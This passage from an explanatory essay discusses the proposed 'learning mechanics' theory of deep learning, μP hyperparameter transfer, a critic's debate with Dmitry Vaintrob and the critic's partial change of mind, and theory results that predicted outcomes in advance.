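
### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues see hyperparameter transfer as one piece of a larger theory, which they call learning mechanics, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They give five lines of evidence that this theory is emerging: networks simple enough to solve, informative limits such as infinite width, simple laws for averaged quantities, theories that separate the effects of different hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

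They cite diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, as an example of recurring behaviour. Models with different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same noise. The internal features of language models and image models also seem to become more alike as the models improve, although Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that this trend depends heavily on the measure of similarity used.

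They also set seven standards for the theory. It should start from the basic equations of training, be mathematical, and make predictions that simple experiments can check. It should describe the training process, the features and the final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful, and explicit about where it fails. By "useful" they mean it should greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, help people design datasets and give safety work a rigorous foundation. μP already meets some of these standards, but not the first, because its derivation relies on assumptions that fail in practice.

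Their paper answers several objections:

- **Decades of work have produced no theory.** Powerful networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and many more people now work on the problem.
- **The systems that theorists understand are far simpler than language models.** Theories of small parts can still be useful. Besides scaling rules, Simon and colleagues point to methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data, which use the neural tangent kernel, and to optimizers such as Muon.
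- **What matters is a model's high-level behaviour.** They compare their theory to physics, the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of models' behaviour to psychology. They expect to need all three.
- **AI will understand itself first.** They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that human oversight requires a theory people can read. The first part of this answer is a forecast from April 2026 and depends on how quickly AI improves at research.

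Theory helped to motivate the Muon optimizer, which DeepSeek has used at very large scale, but Simon and colleagues say it is an open question why Muon outperforms simpler optimizers.

### A sceptic's partial change of mind

Sceptics argue that this research has mostly explained results people already knew, and that engineers who train language models have found little use for it. μP is the main exception, but engineers could have found its rules by trial and error, or derived them from a toy network with a few lines of algebra.

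Both points about μP are fair, but the theory still has value. Trial and error takes a lot of compute at this scale, and Kalra and Barkeshli note that a formula fitted to the best learning rates of small models may fail outside the range of the fit. A derivation from a toy network is still theory, though it suggests that the rule needs little of the elaborate mathematics around it.

LawrenceC, who wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, objects to the aims of learning mechanics as well as its results. In the comments on that essay, he argues that after classical generalization bounds failed, the programme "just dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". He wants more research on theory, but he thinks a theory that claims to explain much of deep learning should either offer a clear new insight, as relativity did in physics, or persuade people with interesting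 experimental results.

Dmitry Vaintrob replied with an analogy. Suppose physicists before the Second World War had wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth. They had rough heuristics, a good understanding of the hydrogen atom and some useful limits, none of which explained the sun. Someone could have concluded that they were on the wrong track, but refining those tools led to modern physics.

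LawrenceC answered that physicists of the time knew far more about the sun than this suggests. They had learned what it was made of from its spectral lines. They also knew that a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7% less than four hydrogen nuclei, which pointed to the source of the sun's energy. He thinks deep learning, by comparison, has scaling laws and some doubtful limits, but only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems.

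Within days he partly changed his mind. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he explains that he had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but then learned that it built on earlier work at Google Brain, which had calculated how signals travel through networks with random weights. He now accepts that mean-field theory and its successors form a tradition that has made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice. He plans to recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers.

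He still thinks theorists are far from explaining why networks with so many weights generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn. He also sees little direct value for safety in μP. Simon and colleagues make a longer-term argument about safety, that regulators will struggle to govern a technology nobody can describe clearly.

### Predictions made in advance

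μP is harder to dismiss as an explanation after the fact because it predicted the 2022 transfer results before anyone measured them. Yang and Hu had published its basic scaling rules a year before the experiments.

Among results from 2025 and 2026, the work on learning-rate schedules by Schaipp and colleagues is probably the clearest case of theory with practical value. Changes based on their convex bound lowered the loss of real language models, though only slightly. Feder and Urbanke also correctly predicted the mistakes transformers would make, but on small synthetic tasks.

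The scaling exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues are a less clear case, because calculating them relied partly on the losses of trained models. Simon and colleagues count that work as progress. They also cite work by Kamb and Ganguli, among others, that accurately predicts how diffusion models behave, partly by assuming that the networks are biased towards local patterns in an image. They call this a partial explanation of why different architectures produce such similar images.
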